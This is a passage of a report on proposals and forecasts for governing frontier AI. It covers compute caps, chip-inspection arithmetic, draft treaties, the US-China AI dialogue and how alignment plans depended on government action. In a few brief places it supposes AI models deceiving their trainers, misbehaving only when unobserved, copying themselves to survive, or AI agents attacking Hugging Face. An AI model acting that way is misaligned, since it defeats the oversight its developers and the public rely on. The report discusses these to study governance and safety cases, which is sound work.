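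The inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip. Shavit assumed a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. A company could use about 1,300 of them to finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. A few of those chips would record no fingerprint in that time, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 1 in 8,200 chance of holding the evidence. If that chance is *q* and inspectors check *s* chips, they miss the run with probability (1 − *q*)^*s*. To reduce this probability to 10%, they have to check about 2.3/*q* chips, or 19,000 a month.

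Shavit put the total at roughly 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the job needs 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The same formula gives very different answers for other limits:

| Limit on a training run | Chips to inspect each year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 2.3 million | 2,300 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 230,000 | 230 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 23,000 | 23 |

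These figures apply to runs at least twice as large as the limit. A fingerprint from before a run reaches the limit does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped training there. The number of inspections needed also rises with the world's stock of chips, and faster chips make violations harder to detect because a violator needs fewer of them.

### A single project and a cap on computing power

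Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture helped write two proposals that went much further. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed giving one international institution a monopoly on developing advanced AI. Everyone else would be barred from training runs above a set size, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations. Member states would keep a directory of advanced chips, deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement, and make cloud companies block larger runs.

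MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make provably safe versions. It would move slowly to stronger models if it succeeded, and stop if it did not. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that concentrating safety research in one place might slow it down. They suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though this would be harder to keep secure. *Taking control* (2023) also gave MAGIC the task of preventing others from illegally developing advanced AI.

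In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted legal text under which states would prohibit anyone, including their own armed forces, from developing, possessing or using a model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. States would also regulate models above 10²¹, declare the locations of their large concentrations of chips, and regularly rehearse stopping a dangerous training run. They would set up a hotline between leaders and protect whistleblowers.

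These thresholds were very low. By Epoch's estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 20 times as much compute as the upper threshold, so the treaty would have outlawed a model already in use. A single H100 could reach the lower threshold in about 12 days at the speed Shavit assumed for the chip.

Miotti's treaty was much vaguer about how to deal with violators. States would investigate credible threats and report suspected projects to the UN Security Council, but the treaty left its enforcement agency to later negotiation. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, can both veto the Council's decisions, so they could have blocked action against themselves. Trager and colleagues had already objected to relying on the Council because they considered it too slow and too political.

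### Eventually or at once?

Most of these researchers saw binding international limits as something for the future. OpenAI wrote that the world was "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA", and that companies could first adopt parts of the system voluntarily before individual countries imposed it. Ho and colleagues wrote that "we may eventually need international agreements", because competition between countries might discourage each of them from regulating properly. Shavit wrote that governments might want to enforce limits "in the event that such risks do emerge", and he wanted the technical means to be ready by then. Paul Christiano also expected international coordination to follow regulation.

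Trager and colleagues wanted faster action. They called the problem urgent and wanted states to start the process at a global summit and agree on the regime's structure within six months. There was a precedent for this speed, since 52 governments had negotiated the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization in about a month in 1944. But their scheme presumed that the leading AI countries had begun to regulate at home. They wrote that it appeared likely that national systems combining liability with licensing, or something close to it, "will emerge in the coming years".

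Hausenloy and colleagues called for an "immediate restriction" on advanced AI development outside MAGIC. They reasoned that a system might improve rapidly during training, so testing it afterwards could be too late. Governments do not wait for someone to engineer a biological weapon before controlling it. Miotti's treaty would also have imposed its ban from the start, and the agency could lift the ban only with "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI safely.

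Shavit's limits would take effect after signs of danger, whereas Miotti's would stay in place until someone had proved safety. Because tests can rarely establish either danger or safety, the initial policy would probably have lasted for years.

### Objections and replies

A state could evade these limits by hiding its computing power. Shavit admitted that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the security features his scheme needed, and that governments might be unable to find them. He hoped that these chips would matter less as they aged. Inspectors also had no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, copies can spread without a trace.

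*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts checks by whose cooperation they need. Some work without the suspected country's cooperation, some need access that it grants, and some depend on chip manufacturers. These methods can back each other up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images, records from companies that supply data centres, security cameras, and checks of building designs for hidden rooms. It also says that inspectors would struggle to find a well-guarded data centre that is underwater or otherwise hidden, and that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites. The checks are therefore more likely to catch a huge conventional project than a smaller, carefully disguised one.

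The second objection is that rival states will not trust each other enough to allow inspections. Ho and colleagues thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult". Trager and colleagues added that the nuclear powers had a common interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb, while the interests of the leading AI powers differ more. Shavit answered this objection by pointing out that Russia had let Americans inspect its missiles at random, in exchange for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Ho and colleagues also thought that great powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced AI.

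An agreement could also begin without rival countries. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggested starting with a few major players and using access to their markets to draw in the rest. This could work well on countries that depend on American chips and customers. It is less promising for China, which might respond to a chip ban by making its own chips, and the most important competitor would then remain outside the agreement.

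Nora Belrose raised the third objection, that chips would keep improving during a pause and capability would jump when it ended. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed lowering the cap over time, and the monopoly they proposed would at least let one institution study stronger models in the meantime. But a lower cap is harder to enforce. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold every two years, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² in six years. Shavit's method would then need 27 times as many inspectors. The cap could give researchers more time to work on alignment, but enforcing it would become steadily more expensive and intrusive.

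Hausenloy and colleagues expressly set aside whether governments would ever agree to a moratorium.

### From Paris to a hotline

No government took up any of these designs. At the Paris summit in February 2025, dozens of countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The declaration would not have limited any lab, so the two refusals had little practical effect, but they showed that the countries with the first AI safety institutes would no longer sign even a general statement.

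In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. That October, Hinton, Bengio and thousands of others signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

The United States and China then reached a modest agreement at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. They agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents, according to both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the new dialogue would meet by November.

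The American name for these talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is misleading. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole field, not only for the far more capable systems that OpenAI had in mind. China called the talks the AI Dialogue in its statement. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

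The announcement gave no starting date for the channel, as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out, and did not define which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported what several specialists expected. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. That summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was an obvious example. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

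Triolo also thought that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI, like Trager and colleagues, had expected national rules to come before international ones, but here the order was reversed. The US government had dropped its own mandatory reporting in January 2025, and the state laws that partly replaced it send reports to state officials. An American president might therefore have to warn China about an accident that the company responsible did not have to report to the federal government.

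In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat wider ambitions. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. If they do, each might get better at detecting dangerous abilities, and their testers would at least know one another.

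The agreement contains no limit on training, no shared threshold, no inspections and no penalty. Miotti's draft treaty also had a hotline, but as one of fourteen articles. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that America is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still valued the talks as a way for both governments to understand the risks and build some confidence in each other.

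## How confident were researchers that governments would act?

Few of the people who proposed laws and treaties on frontier AI said how likely they thought governments were to adopt them. Hausenloy and colleagues set the question aside. Hubinger proposed a way for company policies to lead to law and wrote that this would not happen by default, but he gave no odds.

Researchers could want a law and still doubt that it would pass. A researcher who gave a licensing law a 10% chance might still reasonably campaign for it if she thought it would prevent a great deal of harm. But an alignment plan that worked only under that law would, by her own estimate, have at most a 10% chance of working. Surveys mostly show what researchers wanted, while forecasts show what people expected. Researchers' choice of work gives some idea of what government action they were relying on.

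### What researchers wanted

The most detailed evidence of what experts wanted comes from a survey conducted between 26 April and 8 May 2023 and reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Of the 92 experts invited, 51 responded (55.4%). About half worked at AI labs and the rest mostly at universities, think tanks and nonprofits. They rated 50 statements about what labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

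The average score was 1.39. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Support was weaker for the statements that involved telling a government something:

| What labs should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Let outside auditors examine models | 1.8 |
| Pause development if they find dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 1.1 |
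| Tell a state body before deploying a powerful model | 0.9 |
| Tell other labs before deploying a powerful model | 0.4 |

Lab employees gave the statement about notifying a state body before deployment only 0.5 on average, while academics gave it 1.5. With 13 academics in the sample, the difference was not statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues deliberately did not specify which state body they meant, and they suspected that this uncertainty explained the low score for registering training runs. That is plausible, but lab employees also had a commercial reason to be wary. Less than six months later, Biden's executive order required something much like that registration.

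Schuett and colleagues chose experts they considered leading in the field and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. They also suspected that respondents agreed so readily because the statements were abstract. More importantly, they asked what labs should do, so the high scores are not evidence that anyone expected a government to require these practices. They did offer a simple model of how practices become law, in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and lawmakers turn the standards into law. Hubinger later described a similar path for scaling policies, but neither he nor Schuett and colleagues estimated how likely it was.

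An earlier survey asked more directly about strategy. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) reports that the think tank Rethink Priorities questioned 229 people in October and November 2022, before the pause letter and the Bletchley summit, and received 107 replies (47%). Respondents explained their "theory of victory", the main way they thought humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good results. They also rated how they would feel about funding for each of 53 narrower goals. Readers at first had to request access to the summary of results, and Rethink Priorities set rules on sharing it.

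Questions about funding don't measure confidence that governments would act, because a funder can reasonably back an unlikely goal if success would matter enough. Such questions help funders decide where to spend money, and a funder, Open Philanthropy, had commissioned the survey.

In interviews that the research nonprofit FAR.AI published as *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), safety experts were asked how the field might prevent disaster. They focused most on technical solutions, spreading a safety mindset, sensible regulation, and basic science.

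### What a workshop forecast in May 2023

At about the time Schuett's respondents were answering, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, held a two-day workshop with the forecasting site Metaculus. There a smaller group of roughly 20 people, including experts on AI and policy and some of Metaculus' professional forecasters, made numerical forecasts of government action. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reported the results on 16 May, the day Altman proposed licensing to the Senate.

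The participants saw little chance that the United States would act meaningfully before 2027, which they defined as reducing existential risk by more than a trivial amount. They gave a 15% chance that it would require reports on large training runs by 2026, and a 15% chance that it would restrict computing power by 2027. They gave a 7% chance that chips would be required to carry software tracking their use by 2028, an idea loosely related to Shavit's scheme. They gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would have a treaty by 2030 requiring each to be open about its large training runs.

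They were more hopeful about companies, giving a 50% chance that three of the largest labs would jointly commit to constraining development or deployment before 2027. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 arguably met that description, though the companies kept wide discretion over what to do.

The forecast on reporting proved wrong within six months, when Biden's order created a reporting duty. One such surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster, because events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. The order also fits the broader forecast fairly well, since it gave officials information without restraining anyone, and Trump revoked it before 2026.

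Many participants thought that a disaster would make government action more likely. They gave an 80% chance of a "moderate" AI catastrophe by 2030, defined as one serious enough to draw a public statement of concern from a head of state or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. They put the chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 at 30% if such a catastrophe happened by then, and 10% otherwise.

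These forecasts are only loosely consistent. They gave limits by 2025 a 30% chance if such a catastrophe happened by then and a 10% chance if it didn't, so the overall chance was at least 10%. The workshop put the chance of limits by 2027 at 15%, so at least two-thirds of that chance would have to come from the first two years or so, when Congress had barely started on the subject. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Aldred warned that the forecasts had low to moderate resilience, meaning that new information could easily shift them.

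The idea about disasters has held up better than the individual figures. The incidents of summer 2026 prompted the federal bills on blocking models, but no limit on computing power had followed by early December.

### Forecasts on licences, SB 1047 and the executive order

Public forecasting sites provide some further evidence from known dates. Metaculus combines its users' probability estimates, and Manifold lets people bet play money on outcomes. Their users include AI researchers but also many hobbyist forecasters, so their figures reflect informed outside opinion more than the views of the field.

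The day after Altman's testimony, Metaculus opened *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023), a question about the policy he had proposed. In October 2024, the 43 people who had answered it put the chance of licences before 2026 at 10%, with most estimates between 5% and 15%. A few weeks earlier, the price of the same question on Manifold had implied 24%. A year later, the Metaculus figure had fallen to 0.1%.

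Users of both sites were much more confident about milder rules. In September 2024, a related question listed on Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* showed an 82% chance that the US would require testing and evaluation of frontier models by 2028. The chance of a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration by the end of 2027 was only 17%. That October, 44 Metaculus users put the chance of a yes at 83% on will_aldred and Lawrence's question *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*, which had a deadline of 2030.

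In *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, a forum user asked why others gave SB 1047 about a 50% chance of being vetoed when the base rate was 15%. One person replied that Newsom cared more about national politics than state legislators did, because he wanted to be president and would be blamed personally for signing. By 20 September, nine days before the decision, the 35 traders on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put a veto at 77%, a signature at 17%, and the bill becoming law without a signature at 6%. Although the legislature had passed the bill, the veto should have surprised few people who were following it closely.

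The executive order's repeal was easier to predict, at least by late 2024. In January 2024, Metaculus asked whether a president would revoke or materially amend the order before November 2028. The final estimate in *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) was 89%, from 31 forecasters. Trump's election victory probably raised that figure a lot, so it is poor evidence of what people thought when the question opened. The question also covered changes that a Democratic president might have made.

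The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Three days after the election, Samuel Hammond, who had expected the government to use the order forcefully, predicted that "there will likely be a day one repeal" (quoted in Improve the News' collection of predictions, *Will Trump rescind Bidens AI safety order*). After Trump revoked the order, the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) opened with the words "as expected".

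| When | Forecast | Probability | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Required reporting of large US training runs by 2026 (Aldred) | 15% | In force from October 2023 to January 2025 |
| May 2023 | US limits on computing power by 2027 (Aldred) | 15% | None |
| May 2023 | US–China treaty on openness about training runs by 2030 (Aldred) | 16% | No treaty, only a dialogue and a planned incident channel |
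| September 2024 | US or Californian training licences before 2026 (Manifold) | 24% | None |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 (Manifold) | 77% | Vetoed on 29 September 2024 |
| September 2024 | US testing requirements for frontier models by 2028 (Manifold) | 82% | Only voluntary federal testing |
| October 2024 | US or Californian training licences before 2026 (Metaculus) | 10% | None |
| Final figure, by January 2025 | Executive order revoked or materially amended before November 2028 (Metaculus) | 89% | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |

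Before 2025, forecasters expected some American regulation but thought the government was unlikely to gain the power to stop a training run. After Trump returned to office, they also became less confident that milder rules would arrive. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that a federal law, regulation or order would mandate safety checks before January 2029, according to a list of questions beside Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025). Manifold's 82% a year earlier came from a differently worded question on another site, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop. In Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025), forecasters gave a 10% chance that the government would have this power over frontier models before 2028, though only 18 people had answered.

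Even forecasts with many participants need some caution. In November 2025, 106 forecasters, some of them bots, gave a 15% chance that American reporting requirements for AI models would be in place at the end of that year, although Trump had revoked them in January. Some may have been counting California's new law, and others had perhaps not updated their answers.

### Did the field plan as if governments would act?

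How people spent their time is harder to interpret. Habryka argued in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that around 2023 the safety community had to choose between asking governments to slow AI down and asking them to promise action if certain dangers appeared. He estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and money moved to the conditional approach, mostly to testing organisations and to work on policies inside the labs. If he is right, much of the field was working on a plan whose final step was government action.

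Karnofsky thought this was quite wrong. He replied that interest in testing for dangerous capabilities came before scaling policies, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. Testing can also help without any law, for example by warning the public or showing a company where its safeguards fail. METR similarly said it aimed to improve the world's understanding of the risks and to be ready to help if political will increased. Someone could have joined METR in 2024 while thinking that legislation was quite unlikely.

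Habryka's 60% is a rough personal estimate, and the two men disagreed partly about what counts as working on a policy. Hiring numbers do not measure how likely the people hired thought legislation was. It is usually easier to tell what a plan needed from governments by reading the plan.

### People who expected little from the start

Some of the best-known advocates of drastic action were also among the most pessimistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations. In a 2023 essay explaining why he had not signed the pause letter, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, because he thought survival required it. He did not estimate how likely governments were to agree.

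MIRI later shifted its main effort from technical research to persuading governments to accept a halt. A commenter on Karnofsky's post described MIRI as having given up on solving the full alignment problem, so it may have pursued an international halt because it saw even less hope elsewhere, rather than because it had grown more confident in politicians.

Nora Belrose and Yudkowsky both doubted governments, but she feared that a clumsy pause would add to the danger, while he feared that governments would do too little. The modest laws that followed would have surprised neither of them, so we can't judge from those laws whose view of AI itself was better.

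On 3 December 2024, Anton Leicht, a researcher who also worked for the German-based think tank KIRA, concluded in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that campaigning for AI safety policy had achieved so little because the opportunity that opened with ChatGPT was "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". SB 1047 had failed, and he thought the executive order was at risk. He doubted that campaigning had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely.

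Leicht thought campaigners had asked for rules too early. Laws against dangers that do not yet exist impose costs at once and bring benefits later, so few voters reward politicians for them. Campaigners had to describe vivid threats to justify such laws, and those who had relied on the threat of biological weapons lost credibility when evidence suggested that existing models gave only limited help with them. Campaigners' alliances had also brought them opponents. By helping to save the EU's AI Act, they became associated with everything else in it, and SB 1047 had the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members had their own reasons to slow AI down.

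He thought advocates should have concentrated on building up the AI safety institutes, which had gained expertise without provoking much resistance. Officials there could have made a stronger case once the risks became more concrete. But he admitted that this advice assumes danger will grow gradually and give some warning. Anyone who expected a sudden jump, or thought 2023 might be the only chance to act, had reason to push harder.

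Later events partly supported Leicht. Trump revoked the order seven weeks after the article appeared, and the institutes survived under new names. The incidents of 2026 also moved Congress more than the warnings of 2023 had. But Leicht suspected that opponents would be more effective the next time a state tried to pass a safety law, and California and New York both passed one within about a year. Neither law could stop a release, so the opponents' defeat was only partial. The states could act quickly partly because companies already had safety frameworks, which came out of the early campaign that Leicht considered premature.

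### How far to trust what people said afterwards

People tend to remember their old forecasts as closer to the outcome than they were. Participants in the 2026 argument over Anthropic's policy had further reasons to do so, because they were also defending choices about careers and money. An admission is more convincing if it embarrasses the person making it or came soon after the events.

By that standard, the best testimony is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, shortly after the summit ended. He recalled that the safety community had expected governments to respect the process begun at Bletchley even if their priorities changed, and wrote that "many of us, myself included, underestimated the speed and scale" of the political shift. He could not yet know whether the shift would last,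 so he had little reason to adjust his memory to fit a later story. He also suggested that a major international security incident might bring attention back to the risks, as one did in 2026.

Karnofsky's account came later and partly defends his own policy. He wrote that scaling policies appeared when the prospects for strong regulation were "roughly at their peak", a few months after Hinton and Bengio spoke out and shortly before the Bletchley summit. He thought that anyone extending the 2023 trend would have expected a very different 2026. He now believes that METR's original text on scaling policies, which he helped develop, overestimated policymakers' willingness to treat AI as dangerous until someone proved it safe. In the discussion, he added that political will had fallen "well short" of what he and many others had hoped for.

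This was only a hope, since Karnofsky had argued in 2023 that scaling policies would be useful even if political support for regulation was weak. The workshop's figures also suggest modest prospects even as enthusiasm was rising, but its participants met before the extinction statement and the executive order, and may well have given higher odds that November.

Habryka replied that events were "kind of close to where my median was in 2023, maybe a bit above", and that he had never expected much buy-in. His median was his middle estimate, with better and worse outcomes about equally likely. He gave no written forecast from 2023 to support this. His correct prediction about Anthropic's security commitments makes him more credible about the company, but it is weaker evidence of what he expected from governments.

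Habryka and Karnofsky each thought the disappointing record supported the strategy he already preferred. Habryka cited the liability provisions of SB 1047 and proposals in Congress for moratoriums on building data centres as signs of interest in direct measures. Karnofsky had seen almost no interest in slowing AI immediately. Another participant conceded that Habryka's view of scaling policies had held up better than his own, but disputed much of the rest. This concession is stronger evidence than either side's claim to have been right, because it counted against the speaker.

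Retrospective judgements can also go out of date quickly. Hubinger and Karnofsky were pessimistic about regulation in February 2026, and as late as May, traders on Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* gave a 26% chance that a federal law or order would impose a new safety requirement on AI developers that year. The June order, which is voluntary, probably did not meet that test. But by December Congress was considering several bills that would let the government block a model, and it had not come close to considering such bills in 2023. The chances of a binding American law were then probably better than at Karnofsky's supposed peak, though no such law had passed.

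## Which plans for aligning advanced AI assumed that governments would act?

A government can do four things for alignment researchers that they cannot do themselves. It can slow down every developer, which gives researchers more time. It can make reluctant companies take the precautions that careful ones already take. It can help protect model weights from foreign intelligence services. It can also judge a company's evidence that a model is safe, with the power to reject that evidence. The published plans for aligning advanced AI relied on this help to very different degrees.

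One way to judge how much a plan depended on governments is to imagine it without any government action. Government action was necessary if the plan could no longer reach its own goal, and helpful if the plan could still work but with worse odds. If little would change, the plan did not depend on governments.

### How much time a rule could buy

Time is the easiest of the four to quantify. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose comments Karnofsky published in 2023, compared AI with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Protest movements cut the adoption of both by more than half, but the countries that ignored the protests did not capture all the world's food production or electricity-intensive industry. Shulman thought AI would be different because effective compute was growing at least fourfold a year, so a developer with few resources could soon match what a rich one had done earlier.

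Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a rule cuts the resources of developers who defy it to 1/*k* of what they would otherwise have. Those developers reach any given level of capability log *k* / log *g* years late. With fourfold growth, cutting their resources to a half delays them by six months, and cutting their resources to a sixteenth delays them by two years. If growth speeds up to sixteenfold a year, as it might once AI systems do much of the research, the delays shrink to three months and one year.

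Shulman still thought such a delay was worth having, because researchers might get alignment or "AI mind-reading" to work in an extra three, six or twelve months. But this benefit is much weaker than people usually expect from regulation, and it depends on researchers being able to use the extra time.

How well researchers could have used a pause probably depended on when it happened. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point where Anthropic's original policy implied a pause. He thought the earlier pause would have kept researchers from learning from stronger models while barely reducing catastrophic risk. Habryka disagreed with him about much else, but he also thought a short pause in those years would have been useful mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely. He said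 he would probably have chosen to halt at about the level of capability he now expects in early 2027.

If they are right, alignment researchers needed governments to slow AI down several years after the summer of 2023, when politicians were most interested in the idea.

### Plans from Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2023, six months before its scaling policy, Anthropic published its core views on AI safety. The company did not know how hard alignment would be, so it described three possibilities. In the optimistic case, existing training methods would be nearly good enough. In the intermediate case, alignment would take a major scientific effort that could succeed. In the pessimistic case, nobody could reliably control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

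Anthropic planned to do alignment research in the first two cases. In the pessimistic case, it would collect evidence that safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could stop dangerous AI from being built. The plan therefore depended entirely on governments if alignment looked unsolvable, and only slightly otherwise. If no government responded to the alarm, Anthropic could only stop its own work.

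A commenter under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* remembered this alarm as a large part of "the point of having an Anthropic". The commenter argued that by early 2026 the company should have been announcing that its thresholds were triggering, that no lab could tell how dangerous its models were, and that either governments or the labs together had to act. The commenter wondered whether "maybe this whole plan was predicated on Trump not winning". The company wrote its statement twenty months before the election, but a plan to raise the alarm does assume that someone in office will be willing to listen.

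An agreement among the leading labs was the obvious substitute for government action. Another commenter doubted that this could work, because the other labs would have to either include xAI, which outsiders had estimated to be three to seven months behind the leaders, or join forces against it.

OpenAI's plan depended on governments much less. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. It planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, check that this AI was aligned, and run many copies of it to work on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI said that managing superintelligence would also take new institutions, but no technical step in the plan relied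 on them.

OpenAI's Superalignment plan failed for reasons inside the company. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike complained publicly that his researchers had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but no outsider could enforce a promise the company had made to its own staff. A plan that doesn't depend on government action can therefore still fail because nobody enforces a company's promises, which governments are good at doing.

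Sam Bowman, who leads alignment researchers at Anthropic, published a checklist in September 2024 of what the company would have to get right. He divided the checklist into three periods. In the first, before AI systems can do research as well as people, the company has to stay close to the frontier, develop alignment methods good enough for the first such systems, and secure its models. In the second, those systems do much of the safety research. In the third, models are far beyond human ability and it is too late to fix a serious mistake.

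Bowman's checklist has no items for the third period. He expected governments and other large institutions to be so involved by then that Anthropic would no longer make the biggest decisions alone. He didn't ask for this or explain how it would happen. If it doesn't happen, most of the checklist remains useful, but a private company will have to make decisions that Bowman hoped it wouldn't.

In 2026 he was more frank about politics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him as writing, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point, which is sad." He meant the prospects for policy and coordination on which Anthropic based its scaling policy, but the last period of the checklist rested on a similar hope.

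### Karnofsky's playbook

Karnofsky was more hopeful, writing in 2023 that the world had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He therefore avoided the word "plan", which to him suggested near-certain failure unless several unlikely things all happened. Instead he offered a playbook of four kinds of work, each of which could help even if the other three went badly.

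| Kind of work | A modest success | A large success | The government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | More accurate feedback when training the first systems near human level | A cheap method that keeps working far beyond human ability | None |
| Standards and monitoring | Several labs adopt a loose, voluntary standard | Governments turn the standard into law, and the US enforces it abroad | None for the modest success, essential for the large one |
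| A careful lab that succeeds commercially | Money for safety research, and good practices that others copy | A lead of several months, which the lab spends on automated alignment research | None |
| Information security | Stealing a model becomes slow and unreliable even for a state | Little prospect of one, in his view | Possibly retaliation against thieves |

Karnofsky's entry is the only one in the table that strictly requires a government, and that government must be exceptionally forceful. He expected officials to hire people from the labs' voluntary system and copy its rules, since governments generally prefer to take over something that already works. The United States might then impose the rules on other countries without a treaty, by means ranging from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare "or even more drastic measures". He thought people gave up on international standards too easily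 because they pictured only treaties, which are hard to negotiate. Researchers who designed international agencies in the same year mostly hoped to persuade states with market access and mutual inspection.

As an example of the modest version, he suggested a standard under which a lab may not release or greatly scale up a model that could copy itself and survive on its own, unless the lab has shown strong security and publicly explained why it believes the model is aligned. Companies could choose a lenient auditor or drop the standard, as long as they said so. He thought even this would make it more attractive to spend money on alignment, because releasing a model that nobody could show to be safe would bring bad publicity and unhappy employees.

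He took seriously the risk that standards would hold back careful companies while others overtook them, but he expected the less careful ones to have trouble attracting talent and customers. By 2026 he was predicting that if Anthropic paused alone, its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. The situations differ, since pausing alone is a much bigger sacrifice than joining a standard. Still, he considered the reputational pressure that was meant to substitute for a law much weaker than he had three years earlier.

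In this part of the playbook, alignment research also gives governments evidence to use in lawmaking. Karnofsky thought that one really convincing demonstration of a model deceiving its trainers could greatly strengthen the case for standards. He imagined researchers catching a system that had misbehaved and then appeared to improve with training, but was in fact checking each situation for a chance to misbehave unseen.

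The playbook treated government action as helpful. Without it, all four kinds of work would continue, but one of them could not reach its best outcome.

### Safety cases and if-then commitments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors described four arguments that an AI developer could make:

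1. The model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. It might be capable enough, but the safeguards around it would prevent one.
3. It could get past the safeguards, but it can be trusted not to try.
4. People can no longer judge the model themselves, but AI advisers with a good record judge it to be safe.

As models improve, developers can no longer use the earlier arguments and have to rely on the later ones. They can make the first two without solving alignment. In the third, they claim to have solved it, so they need much better evidence than researchers could supply in 2024.

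A safety case also needs a reviewer who can reject it. Karnofsky explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic built its recommendations for the whole industry around safety cases because nobody can yet list the safeguards that would be enough for systems much more capable than today's. He would instead let developers make their own argument and have it judged. He wanted recommendations that he could offer governments as rules to "put in place and enforce" if political will suddenly grew.

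Anthropic chose a less demanding approach for itself. Karnofsky wrote that a safety case exists to show that a company has met a standard, whereas a Risk Report describes the level of risk, whatever it is. A Risk Report is therefore like a safety case without a judge. The company still sets out its evidence, which outsiders can criticise, but a bad result does not stop anything.

If-then commitments needed governments to reach companies that did not volunteer. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) works through the example of a model that could give expert-level advice on producing weapons. He warned that voluntary commitments, and even regulation, might be too hard to enforce everywhere, which would put responsible developers at a disadvantage. He added that almost every way of reducing AI risk has this weakness, except racing ahead and hoping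 for the best.

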